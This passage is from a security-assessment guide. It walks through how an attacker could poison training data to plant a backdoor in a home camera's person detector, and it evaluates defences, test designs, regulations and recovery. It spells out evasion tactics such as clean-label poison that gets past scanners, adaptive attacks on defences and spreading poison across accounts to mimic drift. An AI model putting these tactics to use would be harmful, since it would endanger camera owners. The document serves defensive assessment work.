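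The camera maker could keep FRAME's list of attacks and replace the published success rate with one from its own pilot. If staff found that 1,000 poisoned clips hid a person on 60 per cent of test visits, R would be 0.6 for an owner with 1,000 clips. The assessor could then calculate a separate score for the reseller using the result for 800 clips, so that the rating would again account for the volume of data.

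## Choosing controls and testing whether they work

A risk value of 5 is too high for the camera maker to retain, so it has to reduce the risk. It can choose from well over a hundred published defences against backdoors, but many of them have never been tested against an attacker who knew which defence was in use.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282, gives the maker a way to organise the choice of controls. It sorts them by whether they prevent an attack, detect it, respond to it, resolve it or control its effects, and uses all five categories for data poisoning and again for model poisoning. Other clauses cover tests of resistance to poisoning and the criteria for accepting a test result.

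The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and the catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a faster procedure in which an AI standard can skip its formal vote if the comment stage goes well, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If that happens here, the published text will be close to the May draft, including any faults that readers have pointed out.

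Makers who follow the standard will be presumed to comply with the AI Act only once the EU has cited it. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the only harmonised standard for the Act that had appeared by then concerns quality management. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The example camera is probably not high-risk, but CEN-CENELEC also allows makers of systems that are not high-risk to use the standard.

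The full text of CEN-CENELEC's draft costs at least €149.80 in Germany. The free sample contains the table of contents and stops partway through the definitions. It defines "detect" and "control" but not the other three kinds of measure. It does not show which measures against poisoning the standard requires, how much poisoned data a tester should use, or what counts as a pass. A maker with only the sample can use the five headings only as a checklist.

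Here, "control" means any protective measure, which is how security engineers usually use the word. The draft uses it more narrowly, to mean limiting the consequences of an attack over time.

### Preventing

#### Provenance checks

When a clip arrives, the maker's server can check the camera's signature, compute a hash of the clip and save it with the account number. Just before training, a program computes the hash again and rejects any clip that doesn't match. This stops an intruder who edits stored clips, unless the intruder can also edit the hashes. The maker's data engineers can currently change both the clips and the hashes, so the maker should keep the hashes on a separate system with different administrators.

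The check works only if the clip was sound when it arrived, so it can't detect a false label uploaded by an owner. Cinà and colleagues also suggest randomising when and from whom data is collected. If the camera maker trained on a random half of the clips it received, an attacker would have to send twice as many, and uploading just before the monthly cut-off would give no advantage.

#### Limits per contributor

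Suppose the maker accepts at most four clips a month from each account. An attacker who needs 1,000 poisoned clips in one month then needs

1,000 / 4 = 250 accounts.

If each account requires its own camera, and the attacker buys them second-hand for €80 instead of the usual €100, the attack costs €20,000. Without the limit, the attacker needs only one camera. With the limit, if 250 poisoned clips are enough, the attacker needs 63 accounts, and the cameras cost about €5,000.

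These costs depend on how hard it is to get an account. If the app accepts anyone with an email address, or if a camera can be reset and registered again under another name, the attacker can open all 250 accounts with a single €80 camera. The maker should therefore use the certificate in each device to count clips per camera. Even then, the attacker might return the cameras to the shop for a refund. The reseller who already controls 200 accounts pays nothing extra and can still send 800 clips a month.

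The limit also excludes some clips from honest owners. Owners upload four clips a month on average, but some upload far more than others. If half of them uploaded eight and the rest none, the limit would cut the owners' contribution from 200,000 clips to 100,000. The maker could keep the extra clips and use them only after somebody has checked the labels.

### Detecting

#### Independent relabelling

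In independent relabelling, a second person labels the clip without seeing the first label, and the maker holds back any clip on which the two disagree. This is the most direct defence against the example attack, because anyone who watches the attacker's clips can see a person in them. If owners correct 10,000 labels a month and each check takes 30 seconds, the checks take about 83 hours a month.

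The maker should relabel a random sample of the uncorrected clips as well as checking the corrections. Clips that the owner does not correct keep the camera's own label. Once a backdoor has begun to work, the camera will label people wearing the pattern as "nobody", so the attacker's later clips will enter the training set without any correction for the maker to check.

The method assumes that the labeller is honest and that the clip is harmful because its label is false. It fails against the patterned coat hung on a fence, because everyone will agree that the clip shows nobody. A labelling worker who owns a camera could also use the method to approve their own false labels. If clips were assigned randomly among 40 workers, that worker would receive only about one in 40 of their own.

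The contractor's existing labels need checking too. Suppose a second contractor relabels a random 5 per cent of each worker's 20,000 clips. If one worker has deliberately mislabelled 200 clips, the sample will include about ten of them. But it will also include about ten errors from a careless worker with an error rate of 1 per cent. The number of errors therefore does little to distinguish sabotage from carelessness, and the maker should look at whether the errors involve the same clothing.

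#### Outlier filtering

An outlier filter runs every clip through a model and records the model's internal representation of the clip, which is a long list of numbers. It then compares clips that have the same label and discards the most unusual. This assumes that poisoned examples must differ a good deal from clean ones to change what the model learns. Cinà and colleagues point out that attackers can evade such filters by making smaller changes, though these also weaken the attack.

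Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of 1,000 poisoned clips and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the 999,000 clean ones.

| | Removed | Left in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned clips | 900 | 100 |
| Clean clips | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The filter removes 11 clean clips for every poisoned one. It loses only 1 per cent of the clean data, but the lost clips will tend to show people in unusual clothes, people in wheelchairs and people half hidden by a hedge, so the detector may get worse at finding such people. Having staff review all 10,890 removed clips would take about 91 hours. If the maker filtered only the owners' clips, it would lose 1,990 clean ones, but the contractor's errors would go unchecked.

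A hundred poisoned clips may be too few to create a backdoor. However, an attacker who expects a filter that catches 90 per cent of them can send 2,500 clips to get 250 through. That catch rate also applies only to poison similar to the samples used to measure it.

#### How well published defences work

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. The table below gives some of their results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The figures are averages, and the last two columns are for training sets in which 0.5 per cent of the images were poisoned.

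| Defence | What it does | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Filters outliers from the training data | 69.1% | 53.6% | 41.4% |
| Metasift | Selects clean training data | 12.6% | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| PDB | Changes the training process | 71.6% | 64.6% | 34.3% |
| NAD | Repairs the finished model | 68.3% | 65.1% | 32.0% |
| BadExpert | Screens the finished model's inputs | 82.4% | 81.0% | 66.8% |
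| AIBD | Examines the finished model and its inputs | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

AIBD stopped every attack at this level but ruined the model, even when there was no attack. BadExpert preserved accuracy but let two thirds of the attacks succeed. The best compromises, PDB and NAD, still let through about a third. Spectral Signatures did worse as more images were poisoned, and 95.3 per cent of attacks succeeded when the share reached a fifth.

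The ranking of defences also changed with the dataset. On ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs, most defences either left the backdoor in place or severely reduced the model's accuracy. Only Metasift worked, with attack success of 1 per cent or less and accuracy of roughly 66 to 80 per cent, although it had failed on CIFAR-100. Yet more than 73 per cent of the reviewed defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are small, easy datasets, and only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K.

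Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might improve these results. Their models classify whole pictures, whereas the camera's model must find people in a scene. The smallest poisoned share they tested, 0.5 per cent, is five times the share one camera owner can supply. The camera maker therefore can't tell from these results how much protection a defence would give it, but it can expect any published success rate to change on its own data.

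About 58 per cent of the reviewed papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. This matters because many defences rely on a pattern seen in known attacks. One group of defences assumes that a model learns a backdoor before it learns its ordinary task, and adds a decoy branch during training to absorb whatever the model learns first. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) considers an attacker who knows this and alters the poisoned images so that the model learns them more slowly. The attacker knows the type of model and the clean data, and changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice. Even with slower learning, the altered images planted a backdoor with a success rate of 99.99 per cent.

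#### Backdoor scanning

A scanner examines a finished model and doesn't need the training data, so it is one of the few controls the maker can apply to the public pre-trained network. Neural Cleanse, an early scanner, searches for the smallest change to a set of clean images that makes the model assign them all to a given class. This change is usually scattered over most of the picture in a normal model, but in a backdoored one it may be compact, such as a yellow sticker, because the model has learned to respond to it. For the camera, a scanner would search for a small pattern that stops the model from detecting people.

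The search assumes a small trigger that looks much the same each time. Cinà and colleagues describe how an attacker can interfere with the search by also adding correctly labelled images that contain the trigger. When Abad and colleagues ran three scanners on models they had backdoored, the scanners detected BadNets but missed Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on this problem for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, needs much more computation but was arguably the most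 successful approach in the programme's competitions, particularly as models got larger.

The IARPA teams also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may respond to the grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut just like a backdoor. A scanner alarm therefore doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model, but the maker has a fault to fix either way. A scan that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because attacks with correct labels got past the scanners.

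### Responding and resolving

If a check finds poisoned clips before release, the maker can hold back the update, suspend the accounts involved and set aside everything those accounts have uploaded. This requires an audit trail linking each clip to an account. It also requires judgement, because an honest owner with a dark porch may produce many disputed labels.

Removing a backdoor is harder if the maker has only the model. Reese and colleagues call removing a backdoor without harming ordinary performance an unsolved scientific problem, and a defender can't be sure that a repaired model is clean. The camera maker also has the data, so it can delete the suspect clips and train again. Each monthly model starts from the public network, not from last month's weights, so the backdoor should not carry over unless the public network itself contains one.

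### Limiting the effects

#### Robust combination of federated updates

In products that use federated learning, the server can drop extreme values before it combines the updates that devices send. The server normally averages all the updates, so one extreme update can change the result a lot. Suppose five devices send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 for one weight, and the 9.0 comes from an attacker. The average is 2.6. If the server first drops the highest and lowest values, the average of the remaining three is 1.03, and the attack has almost no effect.

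The server has to guess how many attackers there are. If two of the five devices send 9.0 and it still drops only one value at each end, the average of the rest is 3.67. If it drops too many, it loses honest devices that see unusual scenes, such as cameras in snow. This guess is the subject of *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025). (A "Byzantine" client is one that may send anything.)

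Robust combination works better when honest updates resemble each other. The software described in *ByzFL* (2025) can reduce the differences between honest updates before combining them, and it also simulates attacks so that a maker can test the method it chooses. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a method that has a proven limit on how far attackers can shift the result and that blocked many existing attacks with little loss of accuracy. However, *XFED* (2026) describes an attack on such methods in which the compromised devices don't coordinate with each other. Backdoors are particularly hard to defend against because they may need only small changes, which lie within the range of honest updates.

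#### Certified defences

A certified defence gives a mathematical proof that no attacker with a stated amount of poison can change a particular output. The best-known type divides the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. A poisoned clip added to one part can change only one vote.

Suppose the camera maker split its training clips into 1,000 parts, and for a certain image 800 models voted "person" and 200 "nobody". An attacker would have to change 300 votes to produce a tie, so fewer than 300 poisoned clips can't change the result, however cleverly the attacker designs them. Unlike the filters, this guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the poison.

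The guarantee requires many models, though. Even if they all agreed, resisting 1,000 poisoned clips would take more than 2,000 models, each trained on fewer than 500 clips, and every camera would have to run all of them. The maker could do better by dividing the data by contributor, so that each account affects only one model no matter how many clips it uploads. Twenty-one models in full agreement would then withstand ten malicious accounts. Running them would still be too much for a cheap camera, but the maker could run them on its servers to find owners' labels that differ from most of the models' predictions.

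*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting to language models and certifies an agent's choice of software tools with 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned. The same share of the camera's clips would be 5,000, but a choice among a few tools is a much simpler output than a set of boxes drawn around people.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows the training of one model instead of training many. At each step, it calculates a range for every weight that covers all the values an attacker could cause. An output is certified if no weights in the final ranges would change it. The attacker may either alter many examples slightly or replace a limited number completely. The camera owner is the second kind of attacker, since they can film whatever they like. The calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones,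 so a failure to certify an output doesn't show that an attack exists. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes this uncertainty by calculating the answer exactly, but exact methods usually become very slow on large networks.

#### A second check that does not learn

The maker can also add a check that poisoned data can't affect. The camera's software could compare successive frames, then save the clip and send the owner a silent notice whenever something the size of a person moves for more than three seconds. A programmer sets the size and time without any training, so the patterned coat would not hide its wearer from this rule. Similarly, an app that suggests insulin doses could refuse to exceed a maximum set by the patient's doctor, whatever its glucose model predicts.

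The check must fail for different reasons from the detector. A second neural network trained on the same clips would probably learn the same backdoor, and if the maker adjusted a motion rule automatically from owners' feedback, the attacker could again manipulate it. The rule will also respond to large dogs and passing headlights, the false alerts that people buy cameras with person detection to avoid, so owners may turn the notices off. If only 40 per cent left them on, 120,000 cameras would have no second check.

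### Why a good test score says little about a backdoor

An ordinary release test measures accuracy on clean examples, and a successful backdoor leaves those results almost unchanged. The camera's validation set has 10,000 clips that show a person. If one person in 100,000 wore the attacker's pattern, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that none of these clips contained it, in which case the backdoored detector would pass as easily as a sound one.

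More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this. Suppose the maker tests the detector on 3,000 randomly chosen visitors and it misses none. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p ≈ 0.001. The maker can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the detector misses no more than about 0.1 per cent of visitors.

That limit holds only for visitors like those in the test. A burglar who knows the pattern will choose a coat that has it, and the detector could miss everyone who wears that coat without changing the results of the 3,000 trials. Testing 3,000 people in varied patterned clothing would be more relevant, but the attacker can pick from an unlimited number of patterns.

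### Poisoning a copy of the pipeline

The maker's pilot measures how much poisoned data an attack needs. A better test extends the pilot to check whether the controls stop the attack. ETSI's baseline standard has a general principle on testing, but the maker has to design this test for its own product.

This time the copy of the pipeline should include the upload service, every check and the release test as well as the training program. Staff who know all the controls play the attacker. They send their clips through the upload service from real cameras, because clips placed directly in the training set would bypass the controls under test. At each stage, the team counts how many poisoned clips remain and how many clean ones the control removes. It then counts missed visits as it did in the pilot.

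The team needs the pilot's unpoisoned model and repeated runs here too. Abad and colleagues found that attack success varied greatly between runs for more than half of the defences they repeated. The team also needs a model trained on poisoned data with the new controls switched off, to check that the attack would have succeeded without them. It should decide before testing what counts as a pass.

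The test produces a model with a working backdoor, so the team must keep that model away from customers. The team can sign test models with a separate key that customers' cameras reject, and it can store the poisoned clips where the real training program can't read them.

The results below are invented. They assume a limit of four clips a month per camera and relabelling that finds 95 per cent of false labels. In the last row, the false labels concern people in high-visibility jackets, and the test visitors wore such jackets instead of the attacker's pattern.

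| Test | Poisoned clips sent | Reached training | Visits missed, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| One owner, false labels, new controls off | 1,000 | 1,000 | 240 |
| One owner, false labels | 1,000 | 0 | 8 |
| Reseller with 200 accounts, false labels | 800 | 40 | 10 |
| Reseller with 200 accounts, coats on fences with correct labels | 800 | 800 | 36 |
| One contractor's worker, false labels | 200 | 190 | 9 |

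The controls stop the original attack but not the clips with correct labels, which all reach the training set and raise the share of missed visits from 2 to 9 per cent. A burglar would not rely on a 9 per cent chance of being missed, but a better pattern might raise it further. The worker's false labels have almost no effect, because colleagues' correct labels outweigh them.

### The camera's risks after treatment

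The assessor can now revise the attack-potential scores, giving credit only where a test or design change supports it. The table includes three paths that had no score before. Impact stays at severe for every path, because most owners would switch off the motion notices.

| Attack path | Before: points, risk | After: points, feasibility | Risk after | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
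| Owners' clips, false labels | 11, risk 5 | 27, very low | 2 | Getting 250 clips past the labellers in a month takes 5,000 clips and 1,250 cameras |
| Owners' clips, correct labels | 11, risk 5 | 24, low | 3 | The tested version was weak, so an attacker needs several releases to improve it |
| Contractor's worker | 8, risk 5 | 21, low | 3 | One worker has little effect and would need months to recruit others |
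| Breach of the training store | 18, risk 4 | 21, low | 3 | An intruder must also alter hashes on a separate system, which takes an expert |
| Backdoor in the public network | 17, risk 4 | 17, medium | 4 | None; a clean scan is too weak to earn credit |

All this work lowers the scenario's risk value only from 5 to 4, because the public network is now the easiest attack path and no control on the maker's own clips affects it. The maker could avoid this path by training its own starting network on the standing collection. Suppose this change lowers the share of people detected from 97 to 96 per cent, which still passes the release test. The remaining risk value is then 3.

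That value depends heavily on the elapsed time for the attack with correct labels. If somebody published a pattern that worked within a month, the path would return to 11 points and the scenario to a risk value of 5. In the cybersecurity claim for the retained risk, the maker should record the assumed elapsed time, the labellers' 95 per cent detection rate and the rule that each camera counts once.

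prEN 18282 does not set up its own system for accepting risks. It has a short clause on acceptance and refers the matter to the maker's overall risk management, the subject of a companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The machine-learning team shouldn't accept the risk, since it built the detector and wants to release it. A named executive with the authority to stop a release should sign the claim, after advice from the security team. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company's own tolerance for risk is not a sufficient reason to sign.

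The owners would lose their belongings, but they have no say in the signature. The maker can at least tell them in the instructions that the detector may miss people and that the motion notices will still work if it does.

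## Keeping the assessment valid as the model is retrained

The camera's remaining risk value of 3 describes the product as it was when the assessor finished. Within a month, the maker trains a new detector on new clips, and 200,000 cameras install it. Assessors conventionally assume that software stays fixed between controlled updates. Whether a learned component stays fixed between them depends on where and when it learns.

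### Four ways a product can learn

Some makers train a model once and ship the same weights for the product's whole life. The assessment then describes one file, which a hash can identify, and the data and pipeline that produced it. New evidence can still make the feasibility rating wrong. This happens when somebody publishes a pattern that the detector misses, or when a dataset publisher admits that an intruder altered its images.

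The example camera gets a new model every month, which makes 60 sets of weights over a five-year support period. Nobody will write a separate assessment for each one, so the assessor can describe the pipeline and set limits on what goes into it, such as a list of data sources and a maximum of four clips per camera. The assessment covers every monthly model that the maker trains within those limits, and stops applying when the pipeline goes outside them.

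A camera could also adapt on its own, for instance by adjusting its weights whenever the owner dismisses an alert. After a few weeks there would be 200,000 different detectors, none of which the maker had tested. The assessment can describe only the starting weights, the rule for changing them and any limit on how far they can move. Without a limit, the assessment stops being valid at the first adjustment. The signature check doesn't cover later changes, because the camera checks the weights when it installs them. An attacker who controlled the scene outside one house could teach that camera to ignore them, though the harm would normally stay at that house. As a partial safeguard, each camera could store 200 test images, run its detector on them after every adjustment and restore the starting weights if the results got worse. This would catch general damage but probably not a backdoor.

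In federated learning, the shared model changes with every training round, so a maker that ran one round a night would have about 30 versions a month. The assessment therefore has to describe the starting model, the method of combining updates and the largest share of malicious devices the maker assumes. The assessment is no longer valid if the real share is larger. The maker can't observe that share directly, so it has to watch for indirect signs, such as a jump in newly registered devices or a software flaw that would let someone take over many cameras at once.

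### How retraining differs from an ordinary update

Conventional software also changes constantly, sometimes in behaviour without any new code. An antivirus program, for example, downloads new malware descriptions every day. Attackers have also slipped malicious code into updates that the maker then signed. Retrained models differ from conventional software in what an assessor can do about a change.

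When a programmer changes brake firmware, a reviewer can read the changed lines, work out which functions use them and repeat the relevant tests. The camera's monthly retraining may change no code, but it changes almost every weight, so the reviewer can't test only the part that changed. Nobody can tell from the new weights what the detector will do, and a poisoned month's training data may differ from a good month's by 1,000 clips in 1,000,000.

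A poisoned model carries the maker's valid signature, and that signature is harder to back up with other evidence than one on ordinary software. A second team can rebuild an ordinary program from reviewed source code and compare the result with the signed file. A mismatch reveals code that somebody added during the build. But rebuilding the camera's model from the same poisoned clips, with the same settings, would reproduce the backdoor.

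### How the rules treat change

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a product already on the market that affects its compliance with the essential security requirements or alters its intended purpose. A substantially modified product counts as new, so the maker has to assess its conformity again. Repeating the assessment every month would be a heavy burden for the camera maker.

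The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) lists four questions about a software update: whether it introduces new threat vectors, enables new attack scenarios, changes the likelihood of a known scenario, or changes that scenario's potential impact. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the final text of July 2026 contains much the same test.

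Changes that the maker foresaw and dealt with in its original risk assessment generally don't count as substantial modifications. In one of the draft's examples, a messaging app adds group chats that its maker had already assessed, so the update doesn't count. By the same reasoning, the camera's monthly retraining shouldn't count either, provided that the original assessment described the retraining and its limits and that the limits still hold.

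This is an inference, because none of the draft's eleven examples of software updates involves retraining a model, and the accounts of the final guidance by the law firms Lewis Silkin, Orrick and Addleshaw Goddard don't mention retraining.

A new data source is a harder case. According to Addleshaw Goddard, under the final guidance even a security update may be a substantial modification if it materially alters data flows in a way the risk assessment didn't foresee. Suppose the camera maker started training on clips from another company's doorbells. The data flow would change on the maker's servers, but the effects would reach customers through the model's weights. A cautious maker would apply the four questions to the new source before using it.

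Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends on its effect, not on what the maker intended. A poisoned model could therefore qualify without anyone recognising it at release.

The maker has to keep its risk assessment up to date. For products made in series, Article 13 also requires the maker to take account of changes in the development and production process, which is probably the closest the Act comes to addressing retraining. Orrick adds that the maker must review its regular tests in light of new threats, not just repeat the same tests mechanically.

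Most of the Act applies to cameras sold before 11 December 2027 only if they are substantially modified after that date. Under the draft guidance, makers should be able to show an authority that later updates were not substantial modifications, and a record of each monthly release would help them do so. The draft would have brought the whole product under the Act after a substantial modification, but Orrick reports that the final guidance does not go that far.

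The AI Act is more explicit. Under Article 43, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first conformity assessment. The camera is probably not high-risk, in which case its maker can't rely on this rule. The Commission may issue guidance on how the two Acts apply together.

#### Vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156, adopted alongside the vehicle cybersecurity regulation, requires car makers to run an approved management system for software updates. Before each update, the maker must record whether the update affects any approved system and whether it adds or alters functions. The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, so a file of new weights should count as software even if the code stays the same.

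The maker must also protect the authenticity and integrity of updates. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. These requirements cover delivery and installation, so they would not stop a poisoned lane detector from being installed. The regulation has no provisions on training data, so a car maker has to address poisoning in its risk assessment under UN Regulation No. 155 and use that assessment when deciding what an update affects.

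#### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with retraining more directly. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their expected impact. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the agency reviews the plan with the original application, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application for each. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that a device with full premarket approval must remain safe and effective.

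According to The FDA Group's *Guidance Breakdown*, a change control plan has to specify whether updates are automatic or manual, whether they are the same on every device or vary by site, how often they happen and what triggers retraining. An assessor needs the same information to tell the four kinds of learning apart. Healthcare Dive reported that, as of November 2024, the FDA had authorised change control plans but not yet any AI device that adapts by itself.

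A maker's plan for updating its model does not necessarily protect against changes introduced by an attacker. For example, the plan for an app that predicts glucose levels might allow monthly retraining as long as the average error stays below a limit. A model poisoned to fail for a few patients could still meet that condition.

The FDA's specific advice on poisoning is in a separate draft guidance from January 2025, which covers the whole life of AI devices and names data poisoning as a threat, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. It was still a draft in 2026, according to the consultancy Blue Goat Cyber. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* nevertheless describes a dramatic increase in FDA reviewers' questions about data control and poisoning, even for devices whose only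 connection is a USB port. It would make sense for a maker to put its contributor limits and poisoning tests into the retraining part of the plan, so that a model outside those limits is also outside the plan.

#### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI recommend that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests, but they do not define "major". The number of changed clips is a poor guide, since changing a tenth of one per cent of them may be enough to create a backdoor. The camera maker should therefore treat every retrained model as a new version.

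Another provision fits the camera better. It requires developers to repeat their checks on data whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, which for the camera means every month.

### When to reassess

The assessor can write the limits of the assessment as a list of triggers, each of which reopens part of the work.

| Trigger | Example for the camera | Work to repeat |
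|---|---|---|
| New data source | Clips from another company's doorbells | Asset list, entry routes, poisoning test |
| New labelling supplier | A second contractor takes over half the labels | Attacker table, measurement of label errors |
| Changed contributor mix | New cameras supply a growing share of clips | Volume each attacker can supply, cost of accounts |
| New published attack | A backdoor in similar detectors that needs only 50 correctly labelled images | Feasibility ratings, poisoning test with the new method |
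| New training settings or starting network | A lower learning rate | Pilot, because the amount of poison needed may change |

The contributor mix is the hardest of these to monitor. Suppose about 1,000 cameras start sharing clips in a normal month. Even if owners decide independently, that number will typically vary by about √1,000 ≈ 32 either way. An attacker who needs 250 clips, at four per camera, has to add 63 cameras, which could be mistaken for a busy month. If relabelling catches 95 per cent of false labels, the attacker needs 1,250 cameras, which would more than double the number that start sharing that month. The trigger therefore works much better with relabelling. A patient attacker could still register about 100 cameras a month for a year and then use them all at once.

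Somebody has to be responsible for each trigger. New attacks are easy to neglect because they appear in research papers that a product team has no routine reason to read.

### A release gate for the monthly model

The maker can check most of these limits before it signs each new model. A gate for the camera might have five steps:

1. A program compares the month's data record with the assessment. Any unlisted source, contractor or starting network stops the release until an assessor has examined it.
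2. Staff plant 200 clips with known false labels among those sent for relabelling, and remove them before training. At a detection rate of 95 per cent, the labellers should catch about 190. They would catch fewer than 184 by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so a lower count casts doubt on the ratings that assume 95 per cent.
3. The new model has to detect people in at least 95 per cent of the validation clips that show them. Staff also compare its misses, clip by clip, with last month's.
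4. The team runs the patterns from its own poisoning tests, and any newly published ones, on 400 test visits.
5. A named executive outside the machine-learning team approves the release. The record links the model's hash to its clips, labels, code, settings and test results.

The comparison in step 3 is useful because two models can each miss 300 of the 10,000 clips but miss different people. If the new model misses 120 clips that the old one got right, somebody should watch those 120 and see what they have in common.

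The gate can be strict because rejecting a model does little harm, as the cameras keep using last month's. This holds only if the maker sends security repairs separately from the model, which the Cyber Resilience Act requires where technically feasible. Separate packages also help because the Act requires security updates to remain available for at least ten years, and a maker that bundled a repair with poisoned weights could have to keep offering both.

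None of the five steps searches for unknown patterns, so against a backdoor that relies on one, the gate helps mainly by leaving a record for a later investigation.

### Telling drift from poisoning

Drift is a change in the data or the surroundings that no attacker caused. When people put on hooded coats in November, the camera might miss 5 per cent of visitors at dusk instead of 3. If a patterned coat became fashionable, honest owners might mislabel some of the clips that showed it. Both could look like poisoning in the maker's logs, because the detector gets worse for one group of people although nobody has changed the code. ETSI recommend analysing logs for unexpected behaviour and give drift and poisoning as two possible causes, but do not explain how to tell them apart.

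Staff can compare the current model with one from several months ago by running both on the same new clips. If both miss people in hooded coats, the cause is probably the coats, or an attacker using adversarial clothing. If only the current model misses them, something in the training has changed, and staff should find out who supplied the relevant training clips. Errors from a few accounts or one labelling worker are more suspicious than errors from hundreds of unconnected owners, which suggest an honest cause. A careful attacker will spread the clips over many accounts to make the two cases harder to tell apart.

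The maker should also keep one old model as a permanent reference. If each model is compared only with the previous one, an attacker can make an attack look like drift by keeping each change small. If the detector initially misses 300 in 10,000, an extra 20 misses a month might pass for ordinary variation between training runs. After nine months the detector would miss 480 and still meet the 95 per cent threshold.

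### Poison found after three months

Suppose one owner had attacked the camera before the maker introduced the upload limit and relabelling. The dates and figures are again invented.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The owner uploads 1,000 clips of people in a patterned coat, labelled as showing nobody |
| 1 February | The maker releases a model with the backdoor |
| February and March | The owner uploads 1,000 more clips each month, which the camera itself now labels "nobody" |
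| 1 March and 1 April | The maker releases two more backdoored models |
| 12 April | A customer reports a burglary without an alert, and a neighbour's camera of another make shows the coat |
| 14 April, 15:00 | Staff finish testing a similar coat |

#### Tracing the affected models

Staff test the coat on each of the last four models, using 60 visits per model. January's model, trained on December's clips, misses one visit. The February, March and April models miss 49, 52 and 55. If the coat were adversarial clothing, it would probably have worked on January's model too, so the likely cause is in the clips that arrived in January. The February training record lists those clips, and a search of them for similar coats leads to one account.

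Deleting that account's clips would not be enough, because the backdoored cameras have also labelled other customers' clips since February. An honest customer who owns a similar coat may have sent clips that the camera wrongly marked as showing nobody. If the maker trained a doorbell's model starting from the February weights, the doorbell may have the backdoor too.

#### Returning to a known good version

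ETSI recommend being able to restore a known good state and require a tested recovery plan. In this example, the known good version is January's model, because it detects people wearing the coat and its training data contains no clips from the account or of the coat. The date of discovery doesn't determine which version is good.

Many devices refuse to install older versions of their software, to stop attackers from bringing back faults the maker has repaired. The maker may therefore have to check that the January weights work with the camera's current software and then sign them again under a new version number, which it does on 16 April. Owners lose three months of improvements. Unsold cameras in the warehouse need the same weights before they are sold.

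#### Removing the data and retraining

Deleting clips doesn't undo their effect on weights already trained, so the maker has to train again from the original starting network. First it removes the attacker's 1,000 clips from March, runs January's model on the other 199,000 clips from owners and compares the results with the stored labels. If the results and labels disagree on 3,000 clips, staff can check those in 25 hours at 30 seconds each. The new model then goes through the release gate, with the coat added to the test patterns.

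Recovery would differ for the other kinds of learning. Each camera that adapts by itself would need a reset. In federated learning, the maker would have to restore a model saved before the attacker first took part and repeat the later rounds. Repeating them may be impossible if the devices no longer hold the data. If the maker had combined updates in a way that hid the individual ones, it might not be able to tell when the attacker joined.

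#### Whether the maker has to report

The reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026. They cover products sold before the rest of the Act applies, and they continue after the support period ends. The maker must notify the designated national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, of two kinds of event.

The European Union defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one with "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The backdoor is a flaw in the product, and a burglar used it against a customer's camera, so it should qualify once staff have confirmed it.

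The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security. According to the Act's preamble, this includes incidents in the maker's development or production processes that could increase the risk to users. An incident is severe if it can harm the product's ability to protect important data or functions. Detecting people is the camera's main function, so the poisoned training set would probably be reportable even without a burglary. This is uncertain because the preamble's example is malicious code in an update channel, while the attacker here used an ordinary account. The maker would be wise to report it anyway. If the maker had found the clips before training on them, the event would more likely be a near miss, which it may report voluntarily.

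The deadlines run from the moment the maker becomes aware. In the Commission's reading, reported by cyberresilienceact.eu, that means an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. The customer's complaint on 12 April would hardly be enough, but the coat test on 14 April would. The maker then has these deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours, by 15:00 on 15 April;
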